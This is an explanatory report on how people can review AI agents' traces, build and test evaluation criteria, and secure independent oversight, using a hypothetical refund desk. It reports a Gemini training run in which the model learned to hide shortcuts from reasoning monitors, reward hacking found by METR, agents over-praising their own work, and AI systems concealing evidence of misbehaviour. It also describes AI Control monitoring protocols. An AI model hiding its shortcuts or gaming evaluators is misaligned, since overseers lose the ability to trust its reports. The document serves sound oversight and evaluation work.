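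To test whether the reports were useful, the researchers gave 12 engineers 90 minutes each to improve a spreadsheet agent that passed 27.0% of its tests. Six engineers received a report from the Insights Generator, and their agents passed 57.4% on average. The other six received a report from a simpler system built on Claude Code, and their agents averaged 43.2%. In a second experiment, two groups of eight engineers tried to improve an agent that scored 19.4% on harder professional tasks. The average was 20.5% with the Insights Generator's reports and 18.4% with the simpler system's, a difference that could be chance.

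These experiments show that one report was better than another, at least for spreadsheets. Every engineer received a report, so the experiments don't show whether a report is better than a person's own reading. Another of the team's tests suggests that much of the improvement may have been possible without a report. A coding agent that saw neither traces nor a report raised a spreadsheet agent's score from 41–44% to 78%, while a coding agent with Insights Generator reports raised it to 84%.

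Twelve experts rated findings from both systems one at a time, without knowing the source, and could not tell which report was better. The average ratings were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and the experts barely agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.10). A refund manager who judges a report by how convincing it sounds is therefore unlikely to do much better, and would need to check its claims against some traces.

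These tests also had graders with known answers, which separated failed runs from successful ones so that the Insights Generator could compare them. The refund desk would have only the evaluator's labels, which would count the wrongful refusals as successes. The system can also search without labels, but it would then have to detect something odd in the refusals themselves.

The instructions a person gives a model can matter as much as the amount it reads. FutureSearch's *How to Debug AI Agents by Analyzing Their Own Traces with LLMs* describes an agent that had to find the highest closing price between mid-April and November. The agent found data only for October and reported the highest price in that data. When a staff member simply asked Claude Code to review the trace, it missed the mistake. Claude Code caught it when given written instructions that included examples of common failures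 and ways to test a suspicion.

FutureSearch gives no accuracy figures, and a few chosen examples can't show how often the tool works. But this kind of tool is probably improving quickly. When the company tried the same thing with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it tended to accept agents' claims that they had found the right answer. It needed dozens of narrow checks on every step and still missed many problems, while Opus 4.6 could review a whole trace in one session.

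### What a summary leaves out

A model can catch far more of the failures it is able to recognise than a manager can, because it can read every run. A tool that read all 10,000 of the refund desk's runs and caught 72% of failures, the better of Atla's two figures, would find about 72 of the 100 with a common cause. The manager's 120 random traces would contain one or two of them. Without the tool, the manager would take weeks to find a pattern that it could show them the same day.

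But if the tool makes the same error as the agents, it will find none of the 100. The manager would receive a thorough report on other problems, with no sign that anything was missing.

The manager can check the traces that the report cites and find that a reported pattern is wrong, but the report cites no traces for a pattern the tool missed.

A tool may also find more than a manager can read. *ProbeAgent* turned 1,244 failures into 536 descriptions of what had gone wrong, or about one for every two failures. A person or a model then has to choose which descriptions the manager sees, and a model could rank a rare but serious failure near the bottom of the list.

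The refund manager could spend half of the ten hours checking the tool's patterns and half reading 60 traces drawn at random from the whole week's runs. Assuming they recognise the failure when they see it, 60 random traces a week give a 45% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1% of runs after one week, and a 91% chance after four. Spending all ten hours on random traces would reach 91% in two weeks. Splitting the time would therefore add about two weeks to the search for failures that the tool can't detect, but the manager would find many of the others almost immediately. It would make sense to read the random traces before the report shapes what the manager expects to find.

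## How do reviewers' findings change the evaluation criteria?

An evaluator will keep passing a pattern of failure that a manager has found until somebody changes what the evaluator checks. For instance, OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy only after users had noticed the flattery. Turning a finding into a criterion takes several steps, and people's standards often shift along the way.

### How reading outputs changes people's standards

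In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this shift "criteria drift". They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria and the developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a model evaluator. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

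Nine practitioners tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The model they were checking had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but marking also changed their criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns.

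Reading also showed that participants meant different things by similar criteria. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which searched for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully settle the criteria before judging some outputs. Their evidence is limited. Participants worked on a task the researchers supplied, whereas a refund manager starts with a written policy and experience of complaints. The sessions were also too short to show whether people's standards eventually stop changing. The researchers doubt that they do, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and they compare this to courts, where standards keep developing as new cases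 come in. Their view is plausible, but they didn't test it.

In a more structured study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used such services and five language models to write criteria for tasks such as advising someone with Crohn's disease. They all wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, and again after seeing three outputs. The criteria drifted, but the researchers had asked everyone to refine or add criteria at the second stage, so some change was almost certain. The study also had no comparison group that spent the extra time without seeing outputs.

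Other results from the study suggest that people can write many of their criteria in advance. The dietitians often set precise limits, on added sugar for example, before they had seen any output. Once people and models had seen the outputs, their criteria became more alike because they all wrote about features of those outputs. Someone who reads outputs first may therefore overlook what the outputs leave out. An expert can reasonably draft a rubric before looking at any data if they expect to revise it, although Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls writing one that early a common mistake.

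Drift can also make standards worse. A manager who notices the passport photographs and adds a criterion has learned about a real harm. But the two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised their rule was too strict, or may just have got used to bad outputs. One safeguard is to record, for each change, a reason that doesn't depend on how often the agents fail. Another is to re-mark earlier runs under the new standard. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants instead twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

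### From a wrongful refusal to a tested criterion

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe how to derive evaluation criteria from traces. A person reads traces, writes free-form notes about what went wrong, groups the notes into types of failure and counts each type. The counts help the team decide which checks to write. The team then keeps sampling until new traces no longer add failure types or change existing ones. This is practical advice rather than an experiment, and Shankar also led the study of criteria drift, so the two sources aren't independent.

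Suppose two customers complain that the refund desk's agents refused them refunds even though their parcels had arrived only recently. The manager reads 40 of the week's 500 refusals involving slow deliveries, which takes three hours and 20 minutes.

Husain and Shankar recommend starting with the first failure in a trace, because later problems may follow from it. In one trace, the agent states the wrong deadline, refuses the refund, and then repeats itself while the customer gets angrier. The repetition is easier to notice, but the wrong deadline is the first failure. A useful note would be "ordered 1 March, delivered 14 March, asked 5 April, refused as late" rather than "unfair refusal", which would be too vague to group with other notes.

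The manager can group the same notes by how the failures look or by what caused them:

| Note | Grouped by appearance | Grouped by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refused 22 days after delivery | Wrong decision | Counts from order date |
| Said the deadline was 31 March | Wrong information | Counts from order date |
| Repeated the refusal to an angry customer | Poor tone | Counts from order date |
| Refused without giving a reason | Poor explanation | Gives no reason |

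The manager would have to reopen the trace and check the dates to classify the third note correctly. Otherwise the shop might write a criterion about tone, and its agents would become more polite but still refuse valid claims.

Suppose 8 of the 40 refusals were wrongful because the agent counted from the order date. That is 20% of refusals on slow deliveries, not 20% of all runs. It suggests about 100 such refusals a week, although a sample of 40 is compatible with about 50 to 175.

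The manager then drafts a criterion that a refusal for lateness is correct only if the customer first wrote more than 30 days after delivery. The policy may not specify whether the deadline applies to the customer's message or the agent's reply, so the manager has to decide. Under this criterion, a customer who writes on day 29 and gets a reply on day 31 should receive the refund.

To test the evaluator with the new criterion, the manager labels another 60 refusals on slow deliveries without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, and keeps these examples out of its instructions. Suppose 12 were wrongful and 48 correct, and the evaluator flags 11 of the 12 and 2 of the 48. It agrees with the manager on 57 of 60, or 95%, but an evaluator that approved every refusal would still agree on 48, or 80%. The catch rate of 11 in 12 is more informative, but with so few wrongful refusals, the true rate could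 be anywhere from about 65% to 99%.

A separate trial of EvalGen suggests that skipping this test can let poor checks go unnoticed. Shankar and colleagues marked every output from two tasks themselves but gave the tool only 16 marks per task. They then compared the checks it chose with the full set of marks. The checks for a medical task caught only 33% of the bad outputs. The checks for product descriptions caught 73% but also rejected 39% of the good outputs.

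Once the evaluator is good enough, the shop can correct the agents' instructions and sample again. The weekly scores will be misleading at first because the evaluator now flags refusals that it used to pass. A reported failure rate of 6.4%, for example, would rise to about 7.5% before anyone had changed the agents. To see whether the agents are improving, the manager has to regrade the old runs under the new criterion. The new sample may also raise another question, such as which date counts when an order arrives in two parcels.

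Husain and Shankar suggest a working pool of roughly 100 varied traces, which could still miss a rare failure.

### How an engineer tuned a lenient evaluator

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described how to correct an evaluator by reading its logs. The engineer had built a system that turned a short request into a working application, using one agent to plan the application, another to write the code and a third to evaluate the result. The engineer kept coding and evaluation separate because agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator still tended to grade generously, but the engineer found it far easier to make it sceptical than to make the coding agent critical of its own work.

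Before each stage of work, the evaluator and the coding agent agreed on criteria for what the result should do. One stage of a project to build a video game maker had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the application through a browser, as a customer would, and graded its product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade was below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the coding agent received detailed feedback.

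At first, the evaluator found real faults but reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it often missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, found judgements that differed from the engineer's own, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. After several rounds, the engineer considered its grading reasonable.

The evaluator still missed small layout problems, controls that felt unintuitive, and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly. While playing a game made with the finished system, the engineer got stuck at a wall too high to jump over. When the system later built a music program, the evaluator's feedback was less useful on musical taste because Claude can't hear.

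The logs were valuable because they showed whether the evaluator had missed a fault or had detected it and let it pass. If it detected the fault, stricter instructions may be enough. If the log doesn't mention the fault, the evaluator may need a new criterion, more evidence or a different test. This would apply to the refund desk's evaluator, whose log would show only a calculation from the order date.

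The account gives no error rates, and the engineer doesn't describe testing the evaluator on separate labels, so we can't tell how much the tuning helped or whether the stricter evaluator began to reject good work. The full system produced a playable game when a single agent had not, at more than 20 times the cost, but the planning agent and the agreed criteria may also have contributed to that result.

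### When the criteria don't settle the answer

A well-tuned evaluator may still have to choose between criteria. Suppose one refund agent solves a problem in six turns without explaining the decision, while another explains it clearly but takes twelve. The refund desk's rubric lists a clear explanation and a maximum of ten turns as criteria, but doesn't rank them.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* examined how evaluators choose between two options when the rubric does not settle the choice. Its six open-weight judges often picked a winner even though their instructions told them to defer. The researchers then swapped the order of the options to test whether the choices were stable. In all 577 cases where a judge chose the same option both times, that option had won on more criteria, although the instructions explicitly banned deciding by majority. Many other choices depended on the order. One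 judge, GLM-4-9B, picked the option in the same position both times for 766 of the 1,345 pairs.

Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated this when judges received a score for each criterion and a clear rule. The three models tested broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But judges can't use reasoning to work out a priority that nobody has set. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol pairs of actual responses without saying how to resolve conflicts between criteria. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts (44%), although its own scores showed a conflict each time. In 119 of those cases, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. When explicitly told to defer, it did so in all 400.

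The shop should therefore either set a priority or tell the evaluator to defer, though neither fully solves the problem. The researchers also used 23 pairs of chatbot responses for which four human raters had agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the rule to defer, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. It applied the rule correctly, but its scores on the criteria differed from the raters' and showed no conflict.

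Setting priorities among the criteria lets the evaluator decide more cases, but with more errors. In a test on human ratings of chatbots, the researchers added a rule that no criterion could count more than twice as much as another, which settled 756 more comparisons. Of the new decisions where the rater had an overall preference, 3.9% contradicted it, compared with 0.9% when one option was better on some criteria and worse on none.

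The verdict also depends on who scores the criteria. When the researchers applied one rule to raters' own scores, the result contradicted their overall choices in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they applied it to the average of three other people's scores, the rate rose to 28.8%. At the refund desk, an evaluator could apply the manager's priorities exactly and still reach verdicts the manager rejects if the two disagree about whether an explanation was clear.

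### How a new criterion can go wrong

A criterion may fit the runs that inspired it and few others. In the EvalGen trial, a fully automatic tool wrote a check that looked for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed" in product descriptions. A negative description that used other words would have passed. At the refund desk, the eight wrongful refusals might all involve one courier, whose system records "delivered" when the customer receives the parcel. If another courier uses the same word for arrival at a local depot, the criterion will produce new wrongful refusals.

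Labels from other weeks and other couriers would help catch this problem. The manager also has to replace the labels from time to time, because the 60 labelled refusals are no longer an independent test if the manager rewrites the criterion after seeing its mistakes on them.

The wording of a criterion can influence the agents as well as the evaluator. In another experiment by the Anthropic engineer, an agent designing web pages received the same written criteria as its evaluator. Phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike, which the engineer had not fully anticipated. But even the first designs, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria.

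The refund desk would benefit from telling its agents how to count the 30 days. Telling them that it grades empathy might be less useful, because thousands of replies could end up opening with the same apology. Each apology would seem fine by itself, so the manager would have to read many replies together to notice the repetition.

Criteria also go out of date when the shop changes its policy or its model. The Anthropic engineer found that checking every stage was unnecessary with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that a single evaluation at the end was worthwhile only for work near the limit of the model's abilities. The engineer first removed many parts of the system at once, but performance fell and the engineer couldn't easily tell which parts had mattered, so removing one part at a time worked better.

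The manager could retire old criteria one at a time in the same way. However, if no run fails a criterion, either the agents always meet it or the evaluator can't recognise a violation. Planting a violation would show which is true.

### When agents learn to satisfy the measure

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a Google training run in which a measure improved while the behaviour got worse. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

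During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was disappearing.

If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. On this rough estimate, the model was mostly using fewer telltale words rather than taking fewer shortcuts openly.

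In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is some evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from very few runs. The harm may also depend on how strong the optimisation is. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that light optimisation that rewarded agents for reasoning that satisfied a monitor could make them more capable and better aligned.

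The refund desk doesn't train its own model, so it would probably face less of this pressure. But it might try several versions of the agents' instructions and keep the one that scores best. If the evaluator marks down any run in which the agent admits to skipping a check, that version may just be the one that produces the fewest admissions. The manager relies on these traces for pattern review, so it would be safer to grade what happened to the refund and the customer, and not to penalise agents for what they write about their own mistakes.

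Someone also has to look for agents that are gaming the criteria. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) used a model to flag suspicious runs and separately picked out runs with unusually high scores. Both methods raised so many false alarms that people had to review the results. On one set of runs, the two methods together found five real cases, of which the model caught four and the high-score rule three. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the refund manager should read some runs with surprisingly good scores as well as those with bad ones.

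### How much of this could a model do?

A model could help with nearly every step. Husain and Shankar recommend that a person annotate at least 30 traces before seeing any suggestions. An AI agent can then search for more examples of each failure, and the person accepts or rejects each example. Husain also describes a tool that, as the person annotates, updates the list of failure types, checks earlier traces for each new type and selects what the person should read next. Neither guide compares this arrangement with a fully automatic one, and Husain offers a paid course on the subject.

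In the EvalGen trial, when a person chose the criteria for product descriptions, four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the fully automatic tool's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On the medical task, the two approaches did equally well. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts wrote criteria in response to errors in the outputs and lay users wrote them in response to gaps, but the models did neither.

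These results may not hold for newer models. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and Szymanski and colleagues deliberately gave theirs minimal instructions. Newer systems, such as the Insights Generator, can find recurring failures across thousands of traces. A current model could probably identify the cluster of complaints about late parcels, count the refusals and draft the date criterion.

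Labels for testing the evaluator are harder to delegate to a model. If the labelling model misreads the 30-day rule the same way the evaluator does, the test will show perfect accuracy despite the 12 wrongful refusals.

A model could also try to infer the manager's priorities from a few decisions. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested a simple version of this, using up to four earlier choices from each of 80 human raters to find which weightings of the criteria fit that rater's preferences. This settled 110 more comparisons, but the result contradicted the rater in 16 (15%) of the 106 where the rater had a clear preference. Priorities inferred this way are therefore suggestions for the manager to check against real cases.

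In the refund example, a model could save the manager the three hours and 20 minutes spent reading the first 40 refusals, but labelling the other 60 would still take five hours. A script could do most of that labelling for the date rule from the delivery records. People would still have to label whether an explanation was clear and whether it is acceptable to keep a passport photograph, because the delivery records can't show either.

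## What independence and authority does a reviewer need?

Careful reading achieves little if the reviewer can't act on the findings or has a reason to prefer a particular answer. A manager who decides that the shop mustn't keep passport photographs, for example, needs the power to make the agents stop collecting them. Internal managers usually have more power than outsiders but also more to lose from bad findings, so it is hard to find one reviewer who is both independent and able to act.

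### What makes a check independent in practice

A reviewer needs evidence that the agent did not write. At the refund desk, that evidence includes delivery records, the payment ledger and customers' complaints. A trace is only partly independent, because software records the tool calls but the agent writes the explanations. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. At a minimum, agents shouldn't be able to edit or delete their own logs.

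The reviewer should also have no stake in the result. Suppose the refund manager's bonus depends on keeping costs down. Wrongful refusals save the shop money, so a manager who finds 100 of them a week makes their own results worse. A manager who wrote the agents' instructions has a similar problem, since a systemic failure may be their own mistake. The shop could have someone from another department draw the random sample and read part of it.

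If the manager also answers the agents' questions, a busy week will use up the ten hours set aside for reading traces. People also monitor automation less well when they have other work to do. The shop would have to protect those hours, or at least record how many traces the manager read.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop agents or block a release. OpenAI's testers could voice doubts about the GPT-4o update but couldn't block it. At the refund desk, a manager who can pause refusals on slow deliveries could end the harm the day they confirm the pattern. If they had to wait four weeks for a management meeting, the agents would wrongly refuse about 400 more customers.

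A manager who uses this power in response to a false alarm delays legitimate decisions. One compromise would be to let the manager pause one type of decision for two days, after which a senior colleague has to extend the pause or lift it.

The manager's power also extends only to their own organisation's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents from several organisations interact. If the refund agents negotiated with a courier company's agents, the manager could stop only the shop's agents and would need an agreement with the courier to stop the others.

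### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that cover several of these conditions for "high-risk" systems. These are either products or safety components covered by certain EU safety laws, or systems for specified uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

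| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; report risks and suspend use; keep logs for at least six months |
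| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant |

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

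According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26, but not Article 72, which covers post-market monitoring and is in a later chapter. However, they also include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Because Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect before the same dates.

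Article 14 mainly covers a person supervising a system in use. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", which describes a single decision. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This adds an independent check, but it also covers only one decision at a time.

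The duty to notice anomalies is broader, and a deployer could meet it partly by reading many traces together. Article 72 comes closest to pattern review, since a provider can't analyse performance over a system's life by looking at single outputs. But it places the duty on the provider, who may not have the deployer's traces, and it doesn't require a person to read them. None of the three articles specifies a number of agents per overseer or what share of runs someone must review.

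These duties will not apply to many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Refunds for an online shop are not on the list of high-risk uses, so the refund desk would probably have no duty under Article 14. An agent that screens job applicants would be more likely to count as high-risk.

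Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for agents meant to work largely without people. They say it assumes that a system has clear limits when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. The PocketOS deletion shows why the last assumption can fail. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the coding agent, Railway ran the delete command, and Crane had created the token, so an overseer at any one of the four would have seen only part of the cause.

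Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, oversight should be proportionate to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, so a regulator could demand more for an agent than for a tool that only makes recommendations. But nobody has yet had to show what adequate oversight of 100 agents would look like.

### An outside reviewer inside Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that an outside reviewer can learn a lot, though the public may see little of it. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and the one from August 2026 said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

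In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

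The difference affected whether Anthropic had reached a warning threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This criticism depended on the private estimates, so someone with only the public report could not have made it.

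METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there for over eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

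Publication was more restricted. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, while METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, but outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

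An earlier review had almost the opposite limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The two cases suggest a company may let reviewers publish more when it has shown them less, so readers need to know both what the reviewers saw and what the company removed.

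METR also had no power over the models it assessed. It published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date its findings referred to. A review that late can improve the next report but can't stop a model that employees are already using.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough even for this role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies influenced its process and some of its judgements.

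These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but Gyges wrote before the November reviews, in which METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) of Anthropic's February report, METR had already objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research. After three weeks of testing at each company, METR has also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

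Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise, should hold no equity in the company, and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. Some operational dependence seems unavoidable for anyone who examines secret systems. METR can report bad news more freely than the refund manager because Anthropic doesn't pay METR's staff, but the refund manager can open any trace and may be able to stop the agents the same day.

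### Proposals in Britain and the United States

Legislation could give outside reviewers access and authority that a company can't take back. On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to secure an agreement called the Manchester Compact. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

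The compact is only a proposal, and G20 agreements are usually political commitments rather than binding law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

The principle also leaves open what a person must be able to do. A manager who can stop the agents but has 10,000 unread traces has control in one sense, but will rarely know when to use it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

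In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would answer part of Gyges's objection, since a company couldn't end an official's access on its own. In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described the act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer and reported that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. For now, outside access depends on promises. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators and, with other companies, has signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators.

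Both proposals are mainly about the companies that develop advanced AI. An evaluator at Anthropic might find a fault in the model behind the refund agents, but wouldn't see that the shop's agents were counting from the wrong date.

### Who should carry the duty?

People who want stronger duties for humans argue that somebody must be accountable for what agents do. A named person with legal duties has a reason to ask for time and information, and can point to the law if a superior refuses. Article 26 supports this argument, because a deployer that appoints an overseer without authority or support would breach it.

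The opposing worry is that the reviewer will be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person nearest the failure takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. If the refund manager has signed off on 120 traces a week, the shop could blame them for wrongful refusals in the 9,880 they never opened.

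In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable. His proposal still allows for human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that its form of oversight works.

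That last requirement could ease much of the worry about blame. Suppose the refund desk planted wrongful refusals and its manager reported only one in five of them. The shop would know before anything went wrong that its check was weak, and would find it harder to blame the manager afterwards.

Another option is to make a separate model the main auditor. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, studied a version in which a weaker but trusted model checks the work of a stronger one that might be trying to cause harm. The trusted model scores each output for suspicion, and people review a small, fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. This uses human time efficiently, and a model doesn't tire or have a bonus at stake. But the people who choose the model and write its instructions may have a stake in what it finds, and human reviewers see only the outputs it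 scores as most suspicious.

AI supervisors have had mixed results. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money. The business did substantially better after the company improved the models and tools and added a second agent as "CEO", though we can't tell how much the CEO contributed. When the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A supervising agent was evidently not enough to stop customers from exploiting the system.

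A model may also lack independence from what it reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of Claude models. This is a form of self-evaluation, though it may still catch mistakes in the argument.

Model auditors make the most sense for reading everything, and humans for deciding what is acceptable and answering for it. The refund desk could use a separate model to search all 10,000 runs and still make the manager responsible for stopping a harmful practice. That alone wouldn't keep the manager from being powerless, so the shop would also have to give them the authority to act on the auditor's findings and a way to look for failures the auditor misses.

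### When agents produce more than people can review

Reid and colleagues raise the concern, among others, that oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Faster agents make this worse even if each is as reliable as before, because more work produces more failures while the manager's hours stay the same.

The most direct control is to limit the agents' work to what people can review. If the shop wanted a person to read 5% of all runs, ten hours of reading a week would be enough for only 2,400 runs. 10,000 runs would take about 42 hours, or roughly one full-time reviewer. Few companies will want to cut their agents' work by three-quarters, but if they do this calculation, they at least have to choose between paying for review and openly accepting less of it.

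An organisation can also narrow what agents may do alone. It can withhold tools that an agent doesn't need, and the software around the agent can require approval at certain points. It makes sense to save approval for actions that nobody can undo, to limit approval fatigue. Anthropic's risk report distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as confining agents to an isolated environment. Blocking measures don't depend on someone reading in time.

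A delay can give a person time to review an action before it becomes irreversible. Railway, for example, allows 48 hours to reverse a deletion. The refund desk could hold unusually large payments for a day so that the manager has time to compare them and look for double refunds, though honest customers would wait longer for their money.

Organisations also need to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. If silence counts as approval, as it did for the simulated drones that fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, human control weakens just as the workload rises. Making agents wait for an answer causes work to pile up, as happened when Waymo's vehicles waited at dark intersections. The shop might let a routine refund of 20 go ahead without an answer but require one before an agent deletes a customer's records.

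Software can also pause one type of decision when its count is unusually high. Suppose the agents normally refuse 400 refunds a week on slow deliveries. Chance alone would rarely push the total above 460, so the shop could set the software to pause these refusals at that point and alert the manager. If a new instruction made the agents start counting from the order date and caused 100 wrongful refusals a week, the total would rise to about 500 and probably trigger the pause in the first week. But if the agents had counted from the order date since the shop deployed them, 500 would be the normal total and would not trigger a pause.
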